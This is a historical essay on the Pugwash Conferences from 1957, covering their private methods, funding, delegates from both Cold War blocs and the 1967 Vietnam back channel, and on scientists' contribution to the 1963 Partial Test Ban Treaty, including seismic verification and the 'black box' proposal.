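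### The first conference, July 1957

According to Pugwash's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2003), 22 scientists from ten countries attended the first conference. Seven came from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Burhop was a 23rd participant, but he agreed with Russell and Rotblat to be left off the list because his left-wing politics might make the meeting look partisan. The official 22 included a Harvard law professor, David Cavers, and a psychiatrist, Brock Chisholm, who had been the first head of the World Health Organization.

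Pugwash became known for an informal style that owed much to Eaton's earlier gatherings. His guests spoke for themselves, behind closed doors, and spent the rest of the day boating, playing croquet or talking over meals, some of which were served in a converted lobster-packing shed. The Pugwash scientists set their own agenda and divided into three committees, on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibility of scientists.

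The radiation committee estimated that the bomb tests of the previous six years would cause about 100,000 extra cases of leukaemia and bone cancer over thirty years, about 1 per cent more than would have occurred anyway. The members warned that the true figure might be several times larger or smaller. Scientists from both blocs agreed on this estimate and its uncertainty while American and British officials were still telling the public that fallout from tests did little harm. The final statement called for an end to the arms race and for a system of arms control that would include a suspension of tests, a demand that had not been in the manifesto.

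The participants also aimed to influence governments, keep scientists in different countries talking to one another, and educate the public. These aims were hard to pursue together because officials would be more willing to listen to people who did not campaign against them, while a public campaign needed speakers who were free to say publicly whom they blamed.

### Invitations, privacy and the Continuing Committee

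Before leaving, the scientists set up a Continuing Committee to organise further meetings. Its first members were Russell, as chair, Rotblat, Powell, Eugene Rabinowitch and Dmitrii Skobeltsyn. Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, now edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine on nuclear policy. Skobeltsyn had been on Russell's list but had not signed the manifesto. In 1958 the committee grew to nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) records that it added seats for other countries only in 1962, one each for eastern Europe, western Europe, and India or Japan. For its first five years, then, Pugwash's leaders all came from the three states that had nuclear weapons, although it was founded on an appeal to common humanity.

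The committee chose the place, programme and guests for each conference, and found guests mostly through personal recommendations. Pugwash had no members in the ordinary sense, and nobody could apply to join. People who had attended a conference called themselves "Pugwashites", but they were not guaranteed another invitation, so the committee could quietly drop people without expelling them.

Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it. They circulated their papers in advance and discussed them under a non-attribution rule, which let them use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. At the end, the conference published its main findings and recommendations. The organisers set aside small rooms for private conversations and filled the evenings with banquets, concerts and picnics. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*,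 Kraft and Sachse (2020) describe all this as careful stage management by a leadership that called its methods informal.

From 1958 the committee encouraged scientists to form national groups. There were ten by 1962 and more than thirty a decade later. The groups could work as they liked, but they reported to the committee each year, sent it money, and had to act in ways "consistent with the chief criteria of Pugwash". The conferences grew from 22 people in 1957 to 175 in London in 1962.

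Pugwash's founders chose private talks over public protest for several reasons. They wanted to reach ministers and officials, so they needed participants whom governments trusted. They also had to be careful with the word "peace", which many western officials associated with Soviet propaganda. Soviet scientists might explore an idea in private conversation, but a published record of them departing from their government's position could have ended their careers. Leaving remarks unattributed also gave some protection to western advisers, who had seen Oppenheimer lose his security clearance.

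Rabinowitch also argued, in a letter to Eaton, that Pugwash needed "self-restraint in public statements", above all where a statement might seem to support one side in the Cold War, because it could bring all scientists together only on that basis. He thought a political pronouncement would win brief publicity and have little effect on events. Rotblat similarly wrote in 1958 that holding the meetings mattered as much as what the participants discussed.

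This choice was reasonable, but it sidelined some of the people who had started Pugwash. By the early 1960s the committee regarded Russell, his fellow signatory Linus Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. Russell became president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the British mass movement, and was less and less the discreet participant the committee wanted.

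The committee also defended its methods by appealing to the nature of science. The Vienna Declaration, which the third conference issued in September 1958, stated that scientists of different nations "easily find a common basis of understanding" despite their political differences. Kraft and Sachse call this claim one of Pugwash's useful myths. Participants regularly argued along national lines, particularly during a crisis. The Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing when the conference met in Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961, and Rotblat recalled that this cast a deep shadow over the meeting. But Kraft and Sachse think that the leaders knew they were describing an ideal, and that the ideal gave people a reason to come and to keep coming when relations were bad. This is plausible, since the conferences survived every crisis of the 1960s. The ideal also gave the organisers a reason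 to present political discussions as scientific, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how independent the participants were.

Pugwash's privacy makes its history hard to write. The Continuing Committee's minutes often only list topics, and its members preferred to discuss delicate matters in person or by telephone. Until 1991 they also refused to register Pugwash with the United Nations as a non-governmental organisation, fearing that formal status would restrict them. Historians can usually find out who attended a conference, but often not who passed an idea to whom.

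### Why the scientists broke with Cyrus Eaton

Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. He interfered little with their programmes, and he shared the scientists' belief that people from the two blocs should meet. But he saw their conference as one in a series that would also bring together philosophers, educators and business leaders, and he wanted the participants to speak out. The scientists wanted a meeting of scientists that drew its authority from their science.

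Eaton's politics caused more trouble. In a television interview in May 1958 he compared the FBI to the Gestapo. He called for the dismissal of the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, and for a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union, often mentioning the scientists' conferences as he did so. Conservative commentators began attacking him and Pugwash together. In September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations. Eaton telegraphed Russell and then the rest of the committee to suggest that they endorse it immediately. Rabinowitch refused because he thought the proposal was unrealistic until the two sides had learned to cooperate.

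The quarrel came to a head in May 1960. Eaton's office had prepared the proceedings of the fourth conference with an introduction that called him the founder of the Pugwash movement. Russell's wife, Edith, wrote angrily to Rotblat, asking him to send every participant a statement of the facts. The same month, news came that Eaton would receive the Lenin Peace Prize, a Soviet award. The committee also had to consider money. The Ford Foundation, one of the largest American charities, had recently declined to support a planned conference in India, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because it believed Eaton was already paying for everything.

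At its meeting in June the committee decided to loosen its ties with Eaton and to write a "true history" of Pugwash. Two of the Soviet members, Skobeltsyn and the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, resisted. Topchiev said the others were exaggerating and pointed out that the Soviet Union thought highly of Eaton. Skobeltsyn objected more sharply that the committee also presented its meetings as conferences of scientists when this was not strictly true in every case. In September the three American members published a letter in several newspapers and magazines stating that scientists had initiated and run the conferences and that Eaton had only provided hospitality and money. From then on he could attend as a guest.

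Eaton had not founded Pugwash, and the scientists were entitled to correct him. They could not plausibly call themselves neutral while their best-known patron campaigned for closer relations with one side. But the American members were the keenest to be rid of him because he damaged their standing in Washington, while the Soviet members defended him because he was popular in Moscow. Rotblat's official history, published in 1962, presented the conferences as entirely the work of scientists and reduced Eaton to a donor who had broken a promise to stay in the background.

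The conferences then needed other money, and some came from private donors, who usually wanted to stay anonymous. During the 1960s the host country's national academy of sciences generally paid for the annual conference. This funding was steadier than a single millionaire's and brought prestige. But an academy was an arm of the state in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, and usually close to the government elsewhere, so in giving up an embarrassing patron Pugwash had become partly dependent on the governments it hoped to influence.

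### Delegates from Communist countries

The rule that people came as individuals had the least effect in the Soviet bloc and China, where the state selected scientists it considered politically reliable, instructed them before they left and questioned them when they returned. Topchiev and Skobeltsyn belonged to the Soviet scientific and political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. The Soviet government saw Pugwash as a way to advance its interests. In 1972 the head of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, still had to justify Soviet support for Pugwash in a report to the Academy of Sciences.

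Western organisers knew all this and accepted it because those connections made the Soviet delegates worth talking to. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked in the Soviet archives, described the result as a "paradox of state strength". Outsiders find it hard to get a hearing in a centralised dictatorship, but someone with access to the leaders can take an idea straight to them. Rotblat and Rabinowitch could criticise their governments freely, but officials in London and Washington regarded them with suspicion. Through Pugwash they could talk to Topchiev, who could not criticise his government in public but could report to it.

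The Soviet delegates were also more than messengers. Topchiev became a close friend of both Rotblat and Rabinowitch. The physicist Lev Artsimovich, who joined the committee in 1963, later recalled thinking of official diplomacy as an "outdated chariot". Kraft and Sachse, summarising Fabian Lüscher's research on the Soviet group, write that its scientists were loyal to both the state and Pugwash, and that these loyalties were sometimes in tension. Such a delegate might try to persuade his own government as well as speak for it, although the surviving record rarely shows which he was doing in a given conversation.

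China controlled its delegation more strictly. Gordon Barrett, in *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018), used Chinese archives to show that senior Communist Party officials helped to choose the delegates, shape what they said and set their objectives, which included winning over sympathetic foreign scientists and showing solidarity with the Soviet Union. Barrett found that the Party cared much more about a delegate's political suitability than about his scientific knowledge. He concluded that China attended partly to hide its nuclear ambitions, and that its first atomic test, in October 1964, exposed this deception and was a major reason for its withdrawal.

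The historian John Krige objected to this account in a review in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*. He pointed out that other delegations had national strategies too, and he found no evidence that the other participants, except perhaps the Soviet ones, believed that the Chinese were speaking for themselves or knew nothing of the Chinese bomb project. A country's nuclear weapons had also never disqualified its scientists from Pugwash, as the three states that dominated the Pugwash committee all had them.

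Krige's last point is strong. The United States and the Soviet Union tested bombs and went on attending, and China could have done the same, so its test alone cannot explain its withdrawal. The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union probably mattered too. One of the delegation's purposes had been to show that the two countries were united, and by 1964 they were openly hostile. But Krige's objections do not address Barrett's evidence about how the Party ran the delegation. It may be unfair to single out China for having a strategy, but a Chinese delegate in 1960 was still less free to speak his mind than an American one.

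Doubravka Olšáková's research, which Krige also reviews, shows that the Soviet authorities decided which Czechoslovak scientists could travel and whether the subjects for discussion were suitable. But scientists from small countries in the Soviet bloc had few other places to discuss international policy with westerners, and the Czechoslovaks valued Pugwash as an unusual chance to influence it. In 1964 they hosted a conference at Karlovy Vary that dealt with Germany's borders, a non-aggression treaty between the two alliances and nuclear weapons in central Europe.

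In August 1968 Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end the reforms known as the Prague Spring. Before a meeting in 1969 the Czechoslovak group begged the Pugwash committee not to discuss the invasion. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly. If Pugwash had protected a member's relations with an occupying power by keeping silent about the most serious breach of peace in Europe in years, its claim to independence would have meant little. But the refusal hurt the Czechoslovaks, who had the least freedom to take part in the discussion, rather than the Soviet scientists, whose government had sent the troops.

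### Delegates from the West

Western governments did not generally choose who went to Pugwash in the early years, and American officials often wished that nobody would go. In May 1961 the staff of the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist influence, published a study claiming that Communists had exploited the conferences. It devoted twelve pages to Eaton and also accused Russell of giving the meetings an anti-American tone. The American scientists had publicly parted from Eaton eight months earlier, but the study still associated them with him. Such suspicion made it hard to raise money, because foundations preferred less controversial causes.

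But after the Moscow conference of 1960, officials in Washington and London began to see Pugwash as a useful route to the Soviet leadership, and people close to both governments started to attend. They included Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, the economist Walt Rostow and the Harvard political scientist Henry Kissinger. Britain's participants included Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence, and John Cockcroft, who had directed the country's atomic research. This was Track II diplomacy, meaning talks between influential people from rival states who do not formally represent their governments.

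Official interest in Pugwash also brought restrictions. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the advisory board of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a new government body, to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under the auspices of Pugwash. The Evangelista and colleagues forum also records that some American participants kept in close touch with the White House because this made them more credible to foreign delegates. The scientists therefore had reasons of their own to seem less independent than their rules required.

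In April 1957 eighteen leading West German scientists, including the physicists Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Max Born and the chemist Otto Hahn, published the Göttingen Declaration. They argued that the country was better off without nuclear weapons and promised not to help make them. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the army, was furious and demanded that they sign a statement that his government had never planned to produce its own nuclear weapons. But Krige notes that officials were discussing a top-secret project with France and Italy at the time.

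The Max Planck Society, the country's main research organisation, wanted the foreign contacts that Pugwash offered but did not want to anger Adenauer further. Weizsäcker solved this problem by reassuring the chancellor, even though he had signed the declaration. Adenauer came to see him as someone who would reliably represent West German interests and western values at Pugwash. A new association of scientists concerned with the social effects of their work hosted the national group. Even a public dissenter could therefore become an acceptable delegate, as long as he opposed only a particular policy and remained loyal to the West.

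Austria is a milder case. The physicist Hans Thirring represented Austria at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body for civil nuclear power, and attended Pugwash in a personal capacity. The government welcomed the conferences because it wanted Austria to become a centre for international nuclear affairs, and an Austrian foundation largely paid for the third and fourth. The Austrian scientists shared their government's opposition to Communism and its enthusiasm for nuclear energy.

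Krige concludes from cases like these that it is misleading to contrast the instructed delegates of the East with free western scientists, as historians have often done. In his account, a government has no need to control people who think as it does. Wiesner would have taken the same line whether he attended as a private citizen or as an American official, because he "did not need to be groomed". He would spontaneously present the views that the Washington establishment was already discussing.

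Krige is right that attending as an individual does not make a person's opinions independent. It is more useful to ask what happened to scientists who disagreed with their governments, because agreement and control may produce the same speech at a conference. Only scientists from free countries could disagree openly and return the next year with a different view. Rotblat opposed British nuclear policy for decades and remained at the head of Pugwash, and Pauling loudly criticised American testing despite the trouble it brought him. Czechoslovak scientists had to plead with foreigners not to mention that their country had been invaded.

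Pugwash did much of the western governments' filtering for them. The Continuing Committee wanted participants from across the political spectrum, especially some with links to the establishment. It kept Burhop off the published list, let Russell, Pauling and Szilard drift away, and welcomed advisers whose presence would impress ministers. Krige describes a change from a left-wing group of dissenters to a "politically more orthodox hybrid". Some were unhappy with this, including Japanese participants, who protested that the discussions took nuclear deterrence for granted.

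Governments shaped Pugwash even where they gave no orders, because the organisation depended on them. In 1967 Rotblat described it as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up, a description that assumes governments will decide which ones to adopt. That same year, two participants used Pugwash contacts to carry an offer between governments at war.

### The "Pennsylvania" contacts, 1967

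By the summer of 1967 the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for more than two years. The North Vietnamese government refused to negotiate unless the bombing stopped unconditionally. President Lyndon Johnson wanted something in return, and earlier that year had asked for an assurance that North Vietnam would stop sending troops into South Vietnam. The two governments had no diplomatic relations.

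Kissinger, then a professor and State Department consultant, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June, where he discussed Vietnam with Herbert Marcovich, a French microbiologist who had served on the Continuing Committee. Marcovich had a friend, Raymond Aubrac, who could get a hearing in Hanoi. Aubrac was an engineer and former French Resistance leader, and Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, had stayed at his house during negotiations with France in 1946. The two Frenchmen offered to go to Hanoi. Kissinger told the US government, which code-named the contacts Pennsylvania.

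Marcovich and Aubrac reached Hanoi in late July. They saw Ho, who was old and in poor health, and spoke twice with his prime minister, Pham Van Dong. Dong repeated that the bombing had to stop unconditionally, but indicated that the Americans need not announce the halt and that talks could follow. This would let Johnson stop without a public retreat, and was more than Washington had expected. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had lost faith in the bombing and pressed for a reply.

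In August Kissinger gave the Frenchmen a message that Johnson had approved. The United States would stop its air and naval bombardment on the understanding that this would lead promptly to productive discussions. It would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt during the talks. The Americans considered this a substantial concession because Hanoi no longer had to promise anything beforehand. Hanoi could still see the assumption as a condition, because the Americans would decide what counted as taking advantage and could start bombing again.

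Marcovich and Aubrac asked for visas to take the message to Hanoi just as American aircraft were carrying out some of the heaviest raids of the war around the city. The North Vietnamese refused, saying that the bombing made a visit too dangerous. Washington had approved the targets earlier and bad weather had delayed the attacks, so the timing apparently reflected poor coordination more than a deliberate threat. The Frenchmen instead gave the message to Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, on 25 August. The day before, as a sign of good faith, the Americans had suspended bombing close to the centre of Hanoi, but only there and at first for about ten days.

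On 11 September Hanoi rejected the message as an ultimatum that had arrived after an escalation of the bombing, and repeated its demand for an unconditional halt. Marcovich and Aubrac went on carrying notes for another five weeks. Kissinger came to Paris hoping for a direct meeting, but Bo never agreed to see him. On 29 September Johnson made essentially the same offer publicly in a speech in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 October Bo declined to receive the two Frenchmen, and the contacts ended.

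Better management probably would not have produced a settlement. The August raids gave Hanoi a strong reason to distrust the offer, and a pause in the bombing before the message might have tested Hanoi's intentions properly. But North Vietnamese leaders were already preparing the large offensive they launched in January 1968, and may have wanted to improve their military position before negotiating. Johnson doubted that the channel would lead anywhere, and he became less willing to restrict the bombing for its sake as time passed without a meeting. Formal talks opened in Paris in May 1968, after he had announced a partial bombing halt on his own initiative.

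Pugwash's own history lists Pennsylvania, the attempt to end the Vietnam War, among its work in Track II diplomacy. This fairly describes how the contacts began, since Kissinger and Marcovich knew each other through Pugwash and trusted each other enough to try. After that the organisation had no say. Once the messages were official, Pennsylvania was a back channel, an unofficial route for governments to pass messages or test offers. Johnson and his advisers wrote the offer and chose the bombing targets, and Hanoi decided whether to answer. The intermediaries could explain each side to the other, but they could not change the offer or delay a raid.

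Marcovich and Aubrac wanted the bombing to stop and the war to end. They were not working for American strategy, but for several weeks their aim and Washington's overlapped. Johnson's government could test Hanoi's terms through them and deny the contact if it leaked, and Hanoi could restate its terms without recognising or meeting an American official. The two Frenchmen had made the kind of first contact that Niels Bohr proposed in 1944, but neither government changed its position enough to use it.

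## What did scientists contribute to the 1963 test ban?

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, so it is called the Partial or Limited Test Ban Treaty. Some scientists had campaigned publicly for a ban because fallout harmed people everywhere. Others had worked privately, as government advisers or through Pugwash, on how each side could verify that the other had stopped testing.

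### Pauling's petition

In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, wrote an appeal to end nuclear testing. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) reports that 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks. Pauling then collected signatures abroad and submitted the petition to the United Nations on 13 January 1958. The bound copy among his papers at Oregon State University bears his name and those of "9234 Other Scientists". Many accounts, including the National Library of Medicine's *Linus and Ava Helen Pauling working on a petition against nuclear testing* (1957), give a total of 11,000, which probably includes later signatures.

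Ynetnews' *The scientist who tried to save the world* quotes Pauling's main argument, that each test added radioactive material to every part of the world, where it damaged people's health and would cause serious defects in children of later generations. This appeal to common humanity was more concrete than the manifesto's because the harm was already happening in peacetime and reached people whose governments had no bombs. Pauling also argued for acting quickly, because an agreement was feasible while only three powers had the weapons.

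In a November 1958 speech, which Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009) reproduces, Pauling estimated that each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then living, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases. The first Pugwash conference was a more cautious group, but its estimate works out at a similar figure, about 17,000 cases for each year of testing.

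Edward Teller, the leading scientific opponent of a ban, replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Both men could have been right, since a tiny added risk kills many people when everyone in the world bears it. Their real disagreement was about whether a government could impose that risk on people who had no say in it. Teller and Ernest Lawrence also tried to separate testing from fallout by promising a 95 per cent "clean" hydrogen bomb. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty) (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that such a bomb would have had to be very powerful and explode very high up.

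The campaign had some effect on officials. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes a later State Department history describing "growing pressure on the United States Government" to move towards ending tests. The Soviet government added to the pressure on 31 March 1958 by announcing that it would stop testing if the others did. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, so it took up the campaigners' demand when stopping was easiest. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but the National Security Archive judges that it left Washington in a difficult position.

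In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which published its hostile study of Pugwash the following year, asked Pauling who had helped him gather signatures. He refused because he expected reprisals against them, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Anti-Test Campaign*.

The petition did not explain how governments would detect violations. One of the four Harvard professors who signed it told a reporter that violations would be easy to observe, according to The Harvard Crimson's *University Professors Sign Petition Seeking End to Nuclear Tests*. This was true of tests in the air, but in September 1957 the United States had exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb, code-named Rainier, inside a Nevada mountain without releasing any radioactive material.

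### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Distant instruments can detect an explosion in the air by its sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and sound also carries well through the sea. A bomb that explodes deep enough underground releases no debris, so distant instruments can detect only the shaking of the earth.

Seismographs record this shaking. The first signal to arrive is the P-wave, which travels through the earth much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record its arrival time, seismologists can work out where it started. To decide what caused it, seismologists before 1963 relied almost entirely on a method called first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should move up first at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should move down first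 at some stations.

First motion is hard to read when an event is small, because the P-wave emerges gradually from the background noise and nobody can tell which way the trace moved first. Small earthquakes are also much more common than large ones. Seismologists measure their size by magnitude, which is a logarithmic scale. For explosions at the Nevada test site they later found that

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

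where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton test therefore registers about 3.9 and a ten-kiloton test about 4.7. In 1962 American researchers estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year of magnitude 4.75 or more, but 170 of magnitude 4.0 or more. Anyone who wanted to rule out tests of one or two kilotons, and not just those above ten, had to explain about four times as many earthquakes from weaker signals. A cheat could weaken the signal further by choosing the right ground. In loose sediment a bomb produced a signal only a seventh as large as in the volcanic rock of Nevada, although it would probably leave a visible crater.

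Seismologists could rule out a nuclear test if a seismic event started deeper than anyone could have drilled. But some shallow events would remain doubtful, and the surest way to settle those cases was to inspect the site. Western governments therefore wanted the right to send inspectors into the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for spying.

### The Geneva experts

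Eisenhower responded to the Soviet announcement by proposing a meeting of technical experts. Khrushchev at first objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he gave way in May 1958. Soviet officials thought the meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty, while American officials thought it would establish whether a treaty was feasible.

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton. William Penney, head of the British team, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan. According to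 the agreed report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, this would leave 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that instruments could not tell apart from a five-kiloton explosion. The experts did not settle who would decide when to send an inspector.

This was a real achievement, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn while their diplomats tried to write a treaty.

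In January 1959 the American delegation announced that new underground tests in Nevada had shown that detection was much harder than the experts had thought. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards, a seismologist, and Zavales show that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was approximately zero.

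Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, calculated that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. He thought this might shrink the signal by a factor of as much as 300, but a government panel put the likely factor at about ten. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, helped present the theory to the Soviet delegation late in 1959, and recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned" by the suggestion that they might cheat on such a scale. An American project to test the idea had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting to dig the cavity.

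In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth (1998) used verbatim records of these meetings from the US National Archives and found that Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about what the instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data. This is strong evidence against the claim in Pugwash's Vienna Declaration that scientists of different nations easily find common ground, because the records were made at the time and the scientists were arguing about physics.

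But both sides' objections had some basis. The Soviet scientists complained, reasonably, that fewer than thirty of the American stations were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. A test in New Mexico in December 1961 supported the American doubts. The United States exploded a three-kiloton bomb 350 metres underground, and seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres. The rules that the Soviet side had proposed would have classified it as an earthquake.

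The talks made little progress, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, attributes the test moratorium's failure partly to doubts about verification and partly to domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to look better than the other.

By then Pauling was also thinking about verification. In December 1961 he wrote from Moscow urging Khrushchev to invite American and British seismologists to work with their Soviet colleagues, in a letter now at Oregon State University. The following March he wrote to Kennedy that the United States had no need to resume atmospheric tests because it still had a large lead in weapons technology. The Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History* reprints that letter. Pauling made this argument from national interest alongside the one about fallout.

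### The sealed stations

In the summer of 1962, American research on detection cut the estimated number of larger Soviet earthquakes by more than half. Kennedy asked two experienced outside advisers and the director of central intelligence to review the findings, according to notes on his White House recordings in *Meeting on Nuclear Test Ban*. On 27 August the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, one banning all tests, with fewer inspections than before, and the other banning all but underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected the first because it allowed inspections and the second because it allowed underground tests.

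At the tenth Pugwash conference, held in London the next month, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement suggesting that countries install sealed automatic seismic stations on their territory. The stations were soon nicknamed "black boxes". The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) describes them as large underground vaults that would remain sealed between visits by an international commission.

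The idea answered two objections. Western experts did not trust stations run by the country under suspicion, where swapping a few wires would make an upward movement look like a downward one. The Soviet government did not want foreign staff on its territory. A sealed station would need no resident foreigners, and inspectors could check it for tampering. In an earthquake zone, it would also help identify more earthquakes as earthquakes, leaving fewer doubtful cases to inspect. Witnesses told Congress in 1963 that sealed stations would improve identification by between 15 and 60 per cent.

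Soviet diplomats took up the proposal after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, at first arguing that the boxes would make inspections unnecessary. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three sites for the boxes. He also offered two or three inspections a year, although in November 1961 his government had withdrawn an earlier offer of three.

*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), dated 28 December, welcomed the offer but played down the Pugwash statement. Khrushchev had described the black boxes as a British proposal that the United States had accepted, but Kennedy wrote that officials had reported it to him as a Soviet one. He added that the American signatories had spoken as individuals, without consulting responsible officials, and that "none were seismologists". He took their agreement to show only that the idea deserved further study.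 Because Pugwash participants represented nobody, they could speak freely, but a president could also decline to be bound by what they said.

Kennedy also objected that the three sites were outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. In talks that ended on 31 January 1963, the Americans said that seven stations might be enough, but the Soviet side would not accept more than three.

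The two sides found it harder to agree on inspections. The table shows how many inspections a year each would accept on Soviet territory. A chronology in Time gives dates for most of the offers.

| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 | Time |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none | Kennedy, Time |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 | Kennedy |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 | Time |

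Khrushchev believed that he had already met the American position. He wrote that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told the deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections might be enough. Kuznetsov later said publicly that Dean had offered three inspections and three stations. Dean insisted that he had only ever mentioned eight to ten inspections. His denial, in the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), relies on his memory of a conversation the previous autumn, so it cannot show whether Kuznetsov misheard him or Dean was less careful than he remembered.

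Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have given much certainty. American officials estimated that, without the boxes, about 75 of the 170 Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year would remain unidentified. Seven inspections would cover fewer than one in ten of these, and three would cover one in 25. Both sides were relying on the fear of being caught to deter cheating, and seismologists could not determine whether three visits would be enough. Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspection was unnecessary and that he had offered it only to reach an agreement. Kennedy considered it essential, and he had to satisfy a suspicious Congress. Senator Thomas Dodd argued that the Soviets could secretly develop decisive weapons through tests too small to detect.

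In 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev. They still asked for seven on-site inspections a year, while he had offered three, but they wrote that the difference should not be impossible to resolve. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* records their statement that leaders had to consider the needs of security, "but we also have a duty to humanity".

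### What the treaty banned and what it left

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He dropped his earlier demand for an accompanying halt to underground tests, which Kennedy had resisted in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. In one version, that halt would have lasted five years. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, went to Moscow with instructions to seek a complete ban but to settle for a partial one. The Americans tried to arrange a meeting between Frank Press, the seismologist in their delegation, and Soviet colleagues, but the Soviet side said that all of them were away or unavailable. Within days the negotiators had turned to the western draft of the previous August, and they finished on 25 July.

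The treaty had five short articles. It also banned any test, including an underground one, that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Any party could withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The treaty did not provide for inspectors or black boxes, because each country could detect tests in the three banned environments with its own instruments.

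The black boxes were part of the negotiations for a complete ban, which failed, and contributed nothing to the terms that governments signed. Gronlund writes that Pugwash meetings laid the groundwork for the treaty, but she cites no documents for this. The letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev prove that the proposal reached both leaders, and that Khrushchev offered sites for the boxes within four months of the London conference. They do not show what would have happened without Pugwash. Khrushchev had just come through the missile crisis and wanted better relations, so he might have made some concession anyway. Pugwash's likeliest contribution was to give him a way to accept foreign instruments on Soviet soil, which helped keep the talks going when they might have lapsed.

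The advisers' influence is easier to trace. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower heard mainly from two opponents of a ban, Teller and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The historian Benjamin Greene, whose work Bridger discusses, argues that they misled him into thinking that scientists generally agreed with them. After Sputnik, Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members, including Bethe and Isidor Rabi, largely favoured a ban. In 1958 he agreed to stop testing. Herbert York, who became a senior Pentagon scientist in those years, remembered a "sea change" in the White House's approach to arms control. York was one of the advisers, so his memory alone would be weak evidence, but it fits the sequence of decisions. Bridger also credits Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser and a Pugwash participant,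 with a key role in getting the treaty ratified.

In return for supporting the treaty, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an extensive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better means of detecting violations. Kennedy agreed. Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that this may have won the chiefs' testimony, but "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. On the day it came into force in October, the Nobel committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize.

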